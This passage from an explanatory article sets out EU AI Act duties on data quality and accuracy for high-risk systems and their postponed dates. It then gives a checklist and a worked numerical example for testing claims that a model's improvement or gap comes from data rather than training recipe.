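The EU's AI Act doesn't make that duty depend on which cause contributed more. For high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or education, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, as complete and error-free as possible, and checked for bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting both requirements. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

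A provider who proves that most of a gap came from the data would therefore still be responsible for it under the Act. The split could matter more in a contract dispute between the provider and its data supplier. The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has a narrower duty under Article 26. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Input data here means the cases the system handles, not the examples it learned from.

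None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers. The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

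The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help developers who lack the group labels they need to measure a gap between groups.

### A checklist for published claims

A reader can check a claim that a gap "comes from data" or "comes from the model" with seven questions:

1. Which two averages does the claim compare, and what are the alternative data and recipe?
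2. Did someone train all four systems, and could each change be made separately? If a model wrote or selected the data, whose recipe did that model use?
3. What does each factor contribute in both orders, as Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting?
4. How large is the interaction, and does either contribution change sign?
5. Would another reasonable unit change the shares?
6. How much compute did the systems use, and does the claim concern larger ones?
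7. How many full training runs did each system have, and are the differences larger than the noise?

Suppose a company announces that three quarters of its new model's improvement came from better data. Its report gives reasoning test scores for small versions of the models, trained with 10²⁰ operations. The old version scored 48%, the old recipe with the new data scored 57%, and the new version scored 60%. The new data therefore added 9 of the 12 points.

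The comparison is clear, but one system is missing. Suppose the company then trains the new recipe on the old data, and it scores 55%. The two orders give:

| Order | Data | Recipe | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data change first | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Recipe changes first | 5 | 7 | 42% |

The interaction is −4 points, so each improvement adds less when the other is already present, but neither contribution changes sign. The shares are 75% and 42% whether the scores are expressed in points or log-odds.

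Suppose each system had three full training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Each contribution then has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 1.7. The data clearly help in both orders, and the interaction is probably real. The data contribute 6 points more than the recipe when the data change first, and 2 points less when the recipe changes first. Both differences have a standard error of 2.1, so we can't tell which factor contributes more when the recipe changes first.

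The released models used 10,000 times as much compute as the small versions, and the experiment does not show whether the shares are the same at that scale. If a larger model also wrote a fifth of the new data, part of the data's contribution may be due to that model's recipe.

The company could accurately say that the new data added 9 points to the old recipe and 5 to the new one in small training runs, and that a larger model had written a fifth of that data. It could not accurately say that three quarters of the released model's improvement came from data.
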